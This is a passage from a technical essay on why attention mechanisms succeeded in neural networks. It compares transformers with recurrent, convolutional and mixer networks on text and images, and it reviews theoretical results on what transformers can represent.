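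*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) dropped the recurrence. Its network receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It first gives each word a weighted average of the words in the other sentence, so that "awake" can match "cannot sleep", for example. It then compares each word with its average, adds up the results and classifies the sum. The calculation for one word doesn't depend on the result for another, so a computer can process all the words at the same time.

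This network classified 86.3% of the test pairs correctly with 382,000 weights, not counting the word vectors. The intra-attention LSTM of Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy with 3.4 million. A version that also used attention within each sentence reached 86.8% with 582,000 weights. These results are consistent with the idea that attention works by shrinking the hypothesis space. However, the 382,000-weight network also fit its training examples slightly better than the LSTM, 89.5% to 88.5%, so less overfitting does not explain its test accuracy. A drawback of the small design was that it made almost no use of word order. From a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with a dog inside, it inferred that the dog was pulling the horses.

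### The transformer

Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on that network, proposed replacing recurrent networks entirely with self-attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) did this for translation. Its model, the transformer, keeps the encoder-decoder design. In the basic version, the encoder and decoder have six layers each, and each token is a vector of 512 numbers. An encoder layer has two parts, self-attention and then a small feedforward network that processes every token separately. A *residual connection* adds each part's input to its output, which gives gradients a direct route through the layers.

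Self-attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of weights, which produces a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file and the value like the file's contents. If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each entry of QKᵀ is the dot product of one query with one key, which is the score for that pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, and multiplying by V gives each token its context vector. In Bahdanau and colleagues' translator, the decoder's state was the query, and each annotation was both key and value.

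The term dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in the basic version. If the entries are independent and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of dₖ, so scores typically differ by about 8 or more. If two tokens' scores differ by 8, softmax gives one of them a weight of 0.9997. A weight α changes at a rate of α(1 − α) as its score changes, which is 0.0003 here, too small for gradient descent to learn much. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 reduces the difference to 1 and the weight to 0.73, and raises the rate to 0.20. The scaling makes training easier but doesn't change the hypothesis space, because the weights that produce Q and K could make up for it.

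A single attention operation gives each token one average, which blurs the information it combines. The transformer therefore runs eight operations, called *heads*, side by side. Each head has its own tables, which reduce the 512 numbers to 64, and a further table combines the eight results. Vaswani and colleagues show two heads that link "its" to the noun it stands for, and others that connect "making" with the distant words "more difficult".

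The decoder needs one more restriction. It learns to predict each token of a translation from the tokens before it, but the whole translation is available during training, so the network could copy the next token instead. *Masking* prevents this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The network can then train on every prediction in a sentence in one pass. The decoder also attends to the encoder's output, as in the earlier translation models.

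As in the earlier translators, the attention formula takes no account of the order of the tokens. The transformer therefore adds a *position encoding* to each token's vector:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the token's position, and i indexes pairs of entries in the vector. The first pair repeats about every 6 positions, and the slowest pairs repeat only after tens of thousands. For any fixed k, the same linear function maps the encoding of each position to the encoding k places later. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would help the network learn relative positions.

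The tables for eight heads contain about 1 million weights for a text of any length. An unrestricted linear map between two sequences of 1,000 tokens would need 512,000 × 512,000, or about 262 billion. The transformer is therefore far more restricted than a fully connected network. This does not explain its advantage over a recurrent network, because a recurrent layer also reuses its weights along the sequence. An LSTM layer with 512 units has about 2 million weights. Self-attention removes a further restriction of recurrent layers, that information must travel along the sequence in order.

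### What a layer costs

Self-attention compares each of n tokens with all n tokens. Each comparison takes d multiplications, where d is the length of a token's vector, so the total is about n²d operations. A recurrent layer multiplies its state by a d by d matrix at each of n steps, which takes about nd² operations. The table uses d = 512.

| Layer | Operations, 50 tokens | Operations, 1,000 tokens | Steps in sequence, 1,000 tokens |
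|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, n²d | 1.3 million | 512 million | 1 |
| Recurrent, nd² | 13 million | 262 million | 1,000 |

A self-attention layer needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have numbers, as was the case for nearly all sentences in translation. With vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs almost twice as many operations at 1,000 tokens and about 195 times as many at 100,000, so researchers later developed forms of attention that need fewer. These comparisons ignore constant factors and the operations needed to compute the queries, keys and values.

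The last column matters more for training time. A graphics processor (GPU) can perform thousands of multiplications at once, as long as none of them depends on the result of another. The self-attention layer's 512 million operations can therefore run in a small, fixed number of stages, such as computing the scores and then the averages. The recurrent layer must finish each step before it starts the next, so it needs 1,000 successive rounds of 262,144 operations on any processor. Engineers can use more of the processor's capacity by training on many texts together, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits this for long texts. The advantage applies to training and not to writing text, which a transformer also does one token at a time.

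The same difference affects gradients. To learn that the first of 1,000 tokens matters for the last, a recurrent network must pass a gradient back through 999 steps. If each step weakened the gradient by 1%, about 0.004% of it would arrive. The gates of an LSTM reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a self-attention layer, the gradient between any two tokens passes through one step. Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020) derived bounds on gradient size in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* and proved that adding self-attention to a recurrent network also eases the problem. This agrees with Britz and colleagues' suggestion that attention in translation acted as a shortcut for gradients.

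### The results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained the basic transformer for 12 hours and a bigger one for three and a half days, both on eight GPUs. The table gives BLEU scores and estimated training computation in units of 10^18 operations.

| System | English-German | Cost | English-French | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| Convolutional network with attention | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
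| Best earlier group of networks | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, basic | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

On translation into German, the big transformer scored 3.8 points more than Google's system with the same estimated training computation, and the basic one scored 2.7 points more with a seventh as much. On translation into French, the big transformer used about a sixth as much computation as Google's system. The paper gives its French score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another, both higher than the score of any earlier single network it lists. The paper estimates computation by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an estimate of each GPU's speed, so these estimates overstate the arithmetic done by a network that leaves its processors waiting.

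Vaswani and colleagues also changed one part of the basic transformer at a time and measured BLEU on a separate English-German set, where the unchanged model scored 25.8. With one head the model scored 24.9, with sixteen 25.8 and with thirty-two 25.4. Shrinking the keys from 64 numbers to 16 lowered the score by 0.7 points, and using two layers instead of six lowered it by 2.1. Learned position encodings gave 25.7, about the same as the sines and cosines. Without *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, the score fell to 24.6, so overfitting was still a problem with 4.5 million sentence pairs. None of these tests restored recurrence or limited how far tokens could attend, so they do not show why the transformer outperformed recurrent networks.

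A smaller experiment tested how well a transformer could learn from few examples. A four-layer transformer trained on about 40,000 sentences to produce grammatical analyses scored 91.3 on a 100-point scale. An earlier recurrent encoder-decoder scored 88.3, and a recurrent network with grammatical structure built into its design scored 91.7.

### The case for speed and short paths

If transformers won because they train faster and more easily, a recurrent network should match them given the same training methods and enough computing time. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They started from Google's recurrent translator and added techniques from newer designs, including layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and several attention heads between decoder and encoder. They compared the result, RNMT+, with the big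 transformer, using the same software and data.

| | Transformer, big | RNMT+ |
|---|---|---|
| English-French BLEU | 40.73 | 41.00 |
| English-German BLEU | 27.94 | 28.49 |
| Weights | 375 million | 379 million |
| Operations for a pair of 50-token sentences | 31.2 billion | 28.1 billion |
| Sentence pairs per second on each GPU | 50 | 30 |

RNMT+, the recurrent network, translated slightly better than the Transformer with about the same number of weights. On French, RNMT+ needed 8.5 passes through the data and the Transformer needed 8.3, so neither learned much more from each example. RNMT+ performed fewer operations per sentence pair, but each GPU processed 40% fewer pairs, so Chen and colleagues compensated by using 32 GPUs instead of 16. This is good evidence that self-attention mainly saved machine time in translation, although RNMT+ still used attention to connect its decoder to its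 encoder.

The growth of language models strengthens the case. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights to predict the next token of web text. The loss, which is the average negative log-probability of each token, fell smoothly with the number of weights N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of weights reduces the loss by about 5%, and this held across six orders of magnitude in model size. When they trained on all 22 billion tokens, they saw no sign of overfitting except in the largest models. Larger models needed fewer tokens than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

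This fits poorly with the idea that attention succeeds by shrinking the hypothesis space. A smaller space helps a model avoid functions that fit the training data by luck, but these models hardly had that problem, and enlarging the space reduced the number of examples they needed. A design that trains quickly on huge amounts of text would then beat one that generalizes well from a little. Inductive bias may still be useful, because a good bias can also help a network learn more from each token it processes.

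Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) report evidence for the same conclusion from translation tests in *Why Self-Attention?*. They trained a transformer and a recurrent network with the same software. With 5.9 million sentence pairs for training, the transformer scored 26.7 BLEU on one test set and the recurrent network scored 23.3. With about 135,000 pairs, the two did about equally well. If self-attention had beaten recurrence by restricting the hypothesis space, its lead should have been larger on the smaller dataset. The transformer did better with few examples in the grammar experiment, but that experiment compared networks from different years with different training methods.

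The same study gives less support to the idea that short gradient paths matter. Tang and colleagues tested whether translation networks could make a German verb agree with its subject. They gave each network a correct translation and a copy with the verb changed from singular to plural or the reverse, and counted how often it assigned the correct one a higher probability. When more than ten words separated subject and verb, the transformer was right 97.1% of the time, a recurrent network 95.1% and a stronger recurrent network 96.3%. At distances of 13 words or more, the stronger recurrent network did at least as well as the transformer. A convolutional network, which has shorter paths than a recurrent network, was right only 84.9% of the time. The transformer was clearly better at choosing the right translation for words with several meanings, so its advantage within a sentence seems to lie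 in how it represents meaning. However, sentences are short, and a path of 20 steps may not be long enough to cause problems.

### Where recurrent networks fall behind

Longer texts give a different result. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with the same context length of 1,024 tokens, and compared networks with equal numbers of weights. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the text as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well, where there was more earlier text to use.

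*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) measured how much of the preceding text an LSTM uses by cutting off the text before a certain point and checking how much worse the predictions became. On average, about 200 tokens of context gave nearly the same result as an unlimited context. The LSTMs had no built-in limit of 200 tokens, so they either failed to learn from distant text or failed to store it in one hidden state. A transformer avoids both problems because it keeps a vector for every token and reaches each in one step. This part of its advantage fits both the explanation based on gradients and the explanation that attention widened what networks could represent.

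Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared LSTMs and transformers by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as many to reach 4.4. They estimated that about 1.9 of the loss is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. The remainder fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is the number of operations. Halving this remainder would take about 1,700 times as much computation for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. They extrapolated a gap in computation of about 77 times at the scale they consider typical of notable models in 2017.

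Because Gundlach and colleagues measured computation in operations rather than hours, faster parallel hardware cannot explain this gap. They also gave the larger networks more data, so the transformer's lead grew with the amount of data, whereas the advantage of a restriction would be expected to shrink. But the test was small and put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. The networks had at most 29 million weights, the texts were 128 tokens long, and the LSTMs received gradients through only 32 tokens at a time. The LSTMs also had a single layer, because a second layer made them worse. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) had already found that larger recurrent language models had more difficulty fitting larger training sets. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

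The most direct test of the speed explanation is to remove the speed difference. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train recurrent networks in parallel. The method treats the hidden states for all L tokens as unknowns in L equations, one for each step. It starts with a guess for all the states, replaces each equation with a linear approximation around that guess, and solves the linear equations by combining neighboring steps into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. The solution is a better guess, found in about log₂ L rounds. Three repetitions were enough, so a text of 2,048 tokens needs about 33 rounds instead of 2,048 sequential steps. The method ran up to 665 times faster than processing the tokens in order.

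They then trained transformers and a modified LSTM of nearly equal size on the same text. The table gives perplexities on test data, where lower is better.

| Weights | Training tokens | Transformer | Parallel LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 10.5 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 |
| 2.9 billion | 57.7 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 |
| 6.8 billion | 138.4 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 |

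The transformer was ahead at the two smaller sizes and behind at the two larger ones. This result goes against the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found, and it is the strongest evidence that recurrent networks fell behind after 2017 because nobody could train them at scale. On its own, it could also fit the restriction account, since the transformer's lead disappeared as the data grew, but the number of weights grew too, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Newer recurrent designs also compete with transformers. Mamba2 had the lowest perplexity at every size in the same experiment, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernized LSTM reaches a lower training loss than transformers for the same amount of computation.

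The networks that Danieli and colleagues trained differed from the LSTMs of 2016, however. They took a transformer, with its 24 or 32 layers, residual connections and feedforward networks, and replaced only the self-attention with recurrent layers and a few parts from Mamba. They also simplified the recurrent layers so that the numbers in the hidden state no longer influence each other there, and left that mixing to the feedforward networks. The result therefore kept much of what made the transformer easy to train. Even with the new method, the largest parallel LSTM took 715 milliseconds per training step, compared with 520 for the transformer.

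## 2018 to 2026: Attention applied to large images

By 2020 transformers had become the standard choice for text, but convolutional networks still led in image recognition, partly because an image has far more elements than a sentence and so self-attention needs more computation. Images also give a sharper test of whether attention works by restricting the hypothesis space. Self-attention replaced recurrence in text models, but in image models it had to compete with convolution, which makes stronger assumptions about its input than self-attention does.

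### The cost of comparing pixels

Networks for ImageNet usually receive images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. If every pixel were a token, each attention head would score about 2.5 billion pairs. At 32 bits per score, one head's scores for one image would fill 10 gigabytes. Doubling the image's width and height would multiply the number of pairs by 16.

Using one token for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels avoids most of this computation. The same image then has 196 tokens and 38,416 pairs, which is 65,536 times fewer pairs than with one token per pixel. But attention then compares only whole patches, so another part of the network must capture the detail inside them.

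Early work kept pixels as tokens and limited which pixels were compared. *Image Transformer* (Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that predicts an image piece by piece, as PixelCNN does, and lets each pixel attend only to a neighborhood. These neighborhoods covered up to 256 pixels, compared with 25 for PixelCNN, according to the survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021). The model lowered the best published negative log-probability on ImageNet from 3.83 to 3.77 bits per color value.

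*Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) uses all 50,176 pixels without comparing them with each other. The network has 512 *latent vectors*, a small working memory whose starting values it learns in training. The latent vectors supply the queries and the pixels supply the keys and values, which gives about 26 million pairs. The latent vectors then attend to one another, which takes 262,144 pairs per layer. For M pixels, N latent vectors and L layers, the total number of pairs is MN + LN², compared with LM² if the pixels attended to each other.

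The best Perceiver for ImageNet reads the image eight times, with six layers of attention among the latent vectors after each reading. This requires about 218 million query-key pairs per head, while 48 layers of attention between pixels would require 121 billion. The latent vectors change between readings, so what the network has already extracted affects how it weights the pixels at the next reading. The glimpse networks of 2014 worked similarly, but the Perceiver uses soft attention and processes every pixel at each reading.

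### The Vision Transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simpler design that became widely used, the Vision Transformer (ViT). It applies a standard transformer encoder to image patches with as few changes as possible. ViT classifies an image in six steps.

1. It cuts the image into 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values, or 768 numbers.
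2. It multiplies every patch x by the same learned table of weights E, which turns the patch into a token.
3. It puts an extra *class token* in front. The starting vector of this token is learned and is the same for every image.
4. It adds a learned position vector to each token.
5. It passes the 197 tokens through a stack of transformer layers, in which every token can attend to every other.
6. It turns the final vector of the class token into a score for each category.

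The input to the first layer is therefore

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; …; x₁₉₆E] + E_pos

where E_pos holds the position vectors. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built three sizes: Base, with 12 layers and 86 million weights, Large, with 24 layers and 307 million, and Huge, with 32 layers and 632 million.

This network starts with almost no knowledge of how images are laid out. Its position vectors initially contain no information about which patches are neighbors. During training, nearby patches acquire similar vectors, and the vectors come to reflect the rows and columns of the image. Position vectors improved accuracy only modestly. In a test with five labeled examples per ImageNet category, the Base model scored 64.2% with them and 61.4% without them, when it could only treat the image as an unordered collection of patches.

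In ViT's lowest layers, some attention heads attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby patches. These local heads were less common when a convolutional network processed the image first, which suggests that they serve a similar function to early convolutional layers. ViT thus learned some locality from data, as did the diffusion transformers that An and colleagues trained.

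### Accuracy and the size of the training set

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their models on three collections: ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and Google's private JFT-300M (303 million). They then fine-tuned each model by training it a little further on ImageNet. The best convolutional network trained on the same three collections was a very wide ResNet, a network with residual connections, from *Big Transfer (BiT)* by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019). The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each network classified correctly.

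| Network | Weights | 1.3 million images | 14 million images | 303 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, convolutional | 928 million | 81.30 | 85.39 | 87.54 |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 77.91 | 83.97 | 84.15 |
| ViT-Large | 307 million | 76.53 | 85.15 | 87.12 |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | not reported | 85.13 | 88.04 |

With 1.3 million pre-training images, the convolutional network BiT led ViT by more than three points, and ViT-Large did worse than the smaller ViT-Base, a sign of overfitting. With 14 million images BiT's lead almost disappeared, and with 303 million ViT-Huge was ahead. These ViT scores come from fine-tuning on images 384 pixels wide, while BiT used 480. At about 512 pixels and with some averaging of weights, ViT-Large reached 87.76% and ViT-Huge 88.55%, both higher than BiT.

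The three collections differ in more than size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M, using the same settings for each subset. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The same was true of a larger ViT and ResNet.

On the full collection, where data was no longer the limit, ResNets needed about two to four times as much computation as the transformers to reach the same accuracy. ViT-Large reached 87.12% after 1,567 × 10^18 operations, while a ResNet needed 3,306 × 10^18 to reach 87.22%. A hybrid that ran a convolutional network before the transformer was more accurate than a plain ViT at small compute budgets, but at the largest budget both reached 87.12%.

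These results are the main evidence against the simple claim that attention succeeds by shrinking the hypothesis space. Restriction did lower sample complexity, as theory predicts, but the restricted network was the convolutional one. Self-attention can combine any positions, using weights that depend on the image, and it can imitate convolution when given suitable position information. Attention became competitive on images with fewer built-in assumptions than convolution, by learning the rest from more data.

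Self-attention is far more restricted than a fully connected layer, for both images and text. This helps explain why a transformer can learn from images at all, but not why it could match a convolutional network.

### Training without 300 million images

The transformer's early weakness on small datasets came partly from how Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the ViT-Base architecture and trained it on ImageNet alone. Their model, DeiT, reached 83.1% accuracy on images 384 pixels wide, while the original reached 77.9%. Training took 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

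The improvement came mostly from training on altered copies of the images. The alterations distort colors and shapes, erase random rectangles, blend two images into one, and paste part of one image into another. Without the blending and pasting, accuracy at 224 pixels fell from 81.8% to 75.8%. Each altered copy shows the network a change that should have little effect on its answer. DeiT had to learn from the data some of the knowledge about such changes that convolution builds into the architecture.

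Touvron and colleagues also used *distillation*, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network, its teacher. They added a second extra token beside the class token. The class token learns to predict the correct label y, and the distillation token learns to predict the teacher's answer yₜ:

loss = ½ CE(class output, y) + ½ CE(distillation output, yₜ)

CE is the negative log-probability that the network gives to the answer. The student reached 81.9% accuracy with a transformer teacher that scored 81.8%, and 82.7% with a convolutional teacher that scored only 80.0%. It disagreed with the convolutional teacher on 10.2% of test images, compared with 13.3% for a DeiT trained without a teacher. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherited the teacher's inductive bias. If so, the student learned the bias as a preference, since it can still attend anywhere. After longer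 training, the best version reached 85.2%, more than the same architecture had reached after pretraining on 303 million images.

### Windows and modern convolution

Another response was to restore locality inside the architecture. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, limited self-attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches. For an image of h by w patches with vectors of C numbers, the cost of a layer is

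all patches: 4hwC² + 2(hw)²C

windows of M by M patches: 4hwC² + 2M²hwC

Only the second terms differ, and with windows this term grows in proportion to the number of patches. Because windows reduce computation, Swin can start with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 3,136 tokens for a 224 by 224 image. At that size, the second term is 64 times smaller than for global attention. Between stages the network merges groups of four neighboring patches, so later windows cover more of the image.

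Fixed windows would prevent attention between patches on either side of a border, so every other layer shifts the grid of windows by three patches. The smallest Swin classified 81.3% of ImageNet test images correctly with the shift and 80.2% without it. A DeiT that uses a similar amount of computation scored 79.8%. Shifting the windows helped more with finding and outlining objects, where the network needs fine detail at every position. Liu, Lin and colleagues conclude that a bias toward treating an object the same wherever it appears in an image is still useful, especially for these tasks.

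Better results for windows do not show that attention itself is necessary. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started from a ResNet with 50 layers that scored 76.1% on ImageNet. Training it with a recipe close to DeiT's raised the score to 78.8%. They then copied one feature of Swin after another, except attention:

| Change | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|
| Number of blocks in each stage | 79.4 |
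| Separate 4 by 4 patches at the input | 79.5 |
| One filter per channel, more channels | 80.5 |
| Wide middle layer in each block | 80.6 |
| Filters of 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3 | 80.6 |
| Fewer nonlinear functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer and different normalization layers | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0 |

The larger filters appear to add nothing in the table because the network first had to be rearranged, which lowered its score to 79.9%. The final network, ConvNeXt, scored higher than Swin's 81.3% with about the same number of weights and operations. Nearly half of its 5.9-point gain over the original ResNet came from the training recipe. Some of the improvements attributed to attention in earlier comparisons between transformers and old ResNets therefore had other causes.

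ConvNeXt also did well with more data. After pretraining on 14 million images, its large version scored 87.5%, against 87.3% for a Swin of equal size. Liu, Mao and colleagues also arranged ConvNeXt blocks like those of a ViT, with the same resolution in every layer. At three sizes, this network scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, against 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for ViTs. A filter that covers one channel computes a weighted sum over positions, much as an attention head does, but its weights are the same for every image and position. For classification at this scale, computing the weights from the image seems to have added little accuracy.

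### Mixing patches without attention or convolution

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby et al., 2021) removed both convolution and attention. It arranges the patch tokens in a table with one row per patch and one column per feature. One small fully connected network combines the numbers in each column, which passes information between patches, and another combines the numbers in each row, which mixes the features of a single patch. The weights for combining patches are the same for every image, but any patch can influence any other.

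After pretraining on 300 million images, the largest Mixer classified 87.94% of ImageNet test images correctly and ran 2.5 times as fast as ViT-Huge, which scored 88.55%. The accuracy gap was larger with less pretraining data. The next table compares the Large versions of both networks at 224 pixels.

| Pretraining images | Mixer | ViT | ViT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 71.76 | 76.11 | 4.35 |
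| 14 million | 82.89 | 84.46 | 1.57 |
| 300 million | 84.82 | 85.63 | 0.81 |

Self-attention's advantage over Mixer is largest when examples are scarce and shrinks as they become plentiful, as the restriction account predicts. The Base versions of ViT and Mixer also reached very similar errors on ImageNet's training images, so ViT's lead on test images came from generalizing better. A likely reason is that self-attention applies the same scoring rule at every position, while Mixer has separate weights for each patch position. Whether attention looks like a restriction therefore depends on what it is compared with, since it is more restrictive than Mixer but less restrictive than convolution.

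Jaegle and colleagues found the same differences when they trained each network on scrambled images. They attached position information to each pixel and then shuffled the pixels, using the same rearrangement for every image. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 39.4%, because its filters no longer covered neighboring pixels. ViT, which depends on the grid only when it cuts out patches, fell from 76.7% to 61.7%. The Perceiver stayed at 78.0%, since it treats pixels as an unordered set.

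Jaegle and colleagues report that this flexibility led to overfitting, and they suspected that the Perceiver could memorize a training image from a few pixels. They countered this by reusing the same weights in successive parts of the network, which cut the number of weights about tenfold and raised accuracy on new images. The improvement came from a smaller hypothesis space, but the reduction was due to weight sharing rather than attention.

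### Equal computation

Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that ResNets leveled off sooner than transformers as the training data grew. Many researchers concluded that convolution's assumptions hurt performance at scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this with NFNets, a stronger family of convolutional networks from 2021. They pretrained the NFNets on about 4 billion labeled images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They compared the results with published ViT results, estimating how long each model would take to pretrain on the same type of chip.

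| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining, chip-core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3 | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2 | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3 | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45 | 280,000 |

An extra augmentation step raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. The comparison slightly favors the NFNet, because NFNets were designed around that chip and run less well on others. The ViTs also trained on a smaller version of the collection, with 3 billion images. Despite these differences, a gap between the models large enough to matter would probably still be visible.

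This result weakens the claim, drawn from the 2020 experiments, that convolution falls behind once data is plentiful. That claim rested on comparisons with ResNets, and it failed against a better convolutional design. The experiments still support the claim that transformers need more data or more careful training than convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any network that is expressive enough and passes gradients stably. Training on billions of images seems to make up for most differences in inductive bias, and the results give no sign that attention widened what image classifiers could usefully represent.

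### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

Transformers nevertheless dominate in practice among systems with published designs. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) describes a general-purpose image model with 7 billion weights, trained without labels. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that the model's training set contained 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. The model is a ViT, and its developers distilled it into smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts. The ConvNeXts are convolutional networks that learned from a transformer, the reverse of what Touvron and colleagues did in 2020.

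Vision-language models usually turn an image into tokens with a ViT before a language model processes them. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists the encoders of three open model families, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, and all are ViTs. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder limits attention to windows in 28 of its 32 layers and applies it across the whole image in the other four.

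Early encoders shrank every image to a fixed size. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) notes that this loses information, especially in very large or elongated images. Some later models cut a large image into tiles. Others, including LongCat-Flash-Omni and the models in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) and the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), process it at its original resolution.

Attention again requires a great deal of computation when images are kept at their original resolution. A screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels has about 42,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and attention between all of them would need about 1.8 billion pairs per head, nearly as many as attention between the pixels of a small image. *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) reports that encoding the whole image at its original resolution gives better understanding but still takes a lot of computation, which it reduces by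 merging tokens step by step inside the encoder. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) passes information between patches through a small learned core, much as the Perceiver does with its latent vectors, so that computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches.

Attention is easiest to remove from the early layers. *Beyond MACs* (2026) describes designs that average nearby positions instead of using attention in the first three stages, and keep attention in the last two. *NaViL* (2025) found a similar division in models that learn vision and language together. When the image encoder is small, image tokens attend mostly to their neighbors in the first layer of the language model and more widely in later layers. Small classifiers can do without attention. The attention-free network in *Vision KAN* (2026) scored 80.3% on ImageNet with 3.2 billion operations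 per image, compared with 79.8% and 4.6 billion for a small DeiT.

Attention is one of several workable choices for recognizing images. Its lasting advantage is probably convenience. Smith and colleagues note that transformers can use similar components for different kinds of input, and a transformer can accept image patches and words in one sequence, whatever the shape of the image. A convolutional encoder can supply the patches, but the model must still relate them to the words of a question, and leading vision-language models use attention for that.

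## 2019 to 2026: What has been proved about the functions attention can learn

Experiments on text and images compare whole networks, which usually differ in more than attention. Since 2019, theorists have tried to prove which functions attention can represent and how many examples it needs to learn them. The earliest results seem to contradict the idea that attention restricts the hypothesis space.

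### Universal approximation

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence of n tokens to another, with an average error as small as desired over a bounded region of inputs. The number of layers has to grow to reduce the error, but each layer needs only two one-dimensional attention heads and a feedforward network with four hidden units.

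Without position encodings, reordering a transformer's input tokens reorders its outputs in the same way, so it can approximate only functions with that property. Trainable position encodings remove this restriction.

The result is surprising because a transformer applies the same weights to every token, and each attention score compares only two tokens. The proof builds a network in three stages.

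1. Feedforward layers round every input number down to a point on a grid with spacing δ.
2. Attention layers give each token a number that identifies the whole sequence around it. The word "I" gets one number in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob".
3. Feedforward layers turn each of these numbers into the correct output.

This construction works like a lookup table. For n tokens of d numbers each and a grid spacing of δ, the grid has (1/δ)^(dn) cells, and the network needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. Ten tokens of one number each, with a spacing of 0.1, require 10 billion cells and about 100 billion layers. Yun and colleagues point out that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because a continuous function can have a different value in every cell and the network must memorize them all.

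Universality therefore describes a family of transformers with unlimited depth. A transformer of any fixed size can represent only a small part of these functions. Fully connected networks of unlimited width are also universal approximators, so universality does not show which design has the smaller hypothesis space at a given size. According to *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021), researchers have extended the universality result to transformers that compare each token with only some of the others.

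Yun and colleagues also tested how much of this flexibility a real model uses. In BERT, a 12-layer transformer for text, they replaced some of the attention layers with convolutions, starting from the input. Replacing one or two layers improved the results, but replacing more made them worse.

### Attention that imitates convolution

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that a self-attention layer with K² heads can compute any convolution with K by K filters, provided the heads are large enough. A 3 by 3 filter takes nine heads. Each head handles one shift Δ, such as one pixel up and one to the left. It ignores the contents of the image and gives a pixel at shift s from the current one the score

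−α ‖s − Δ‖²

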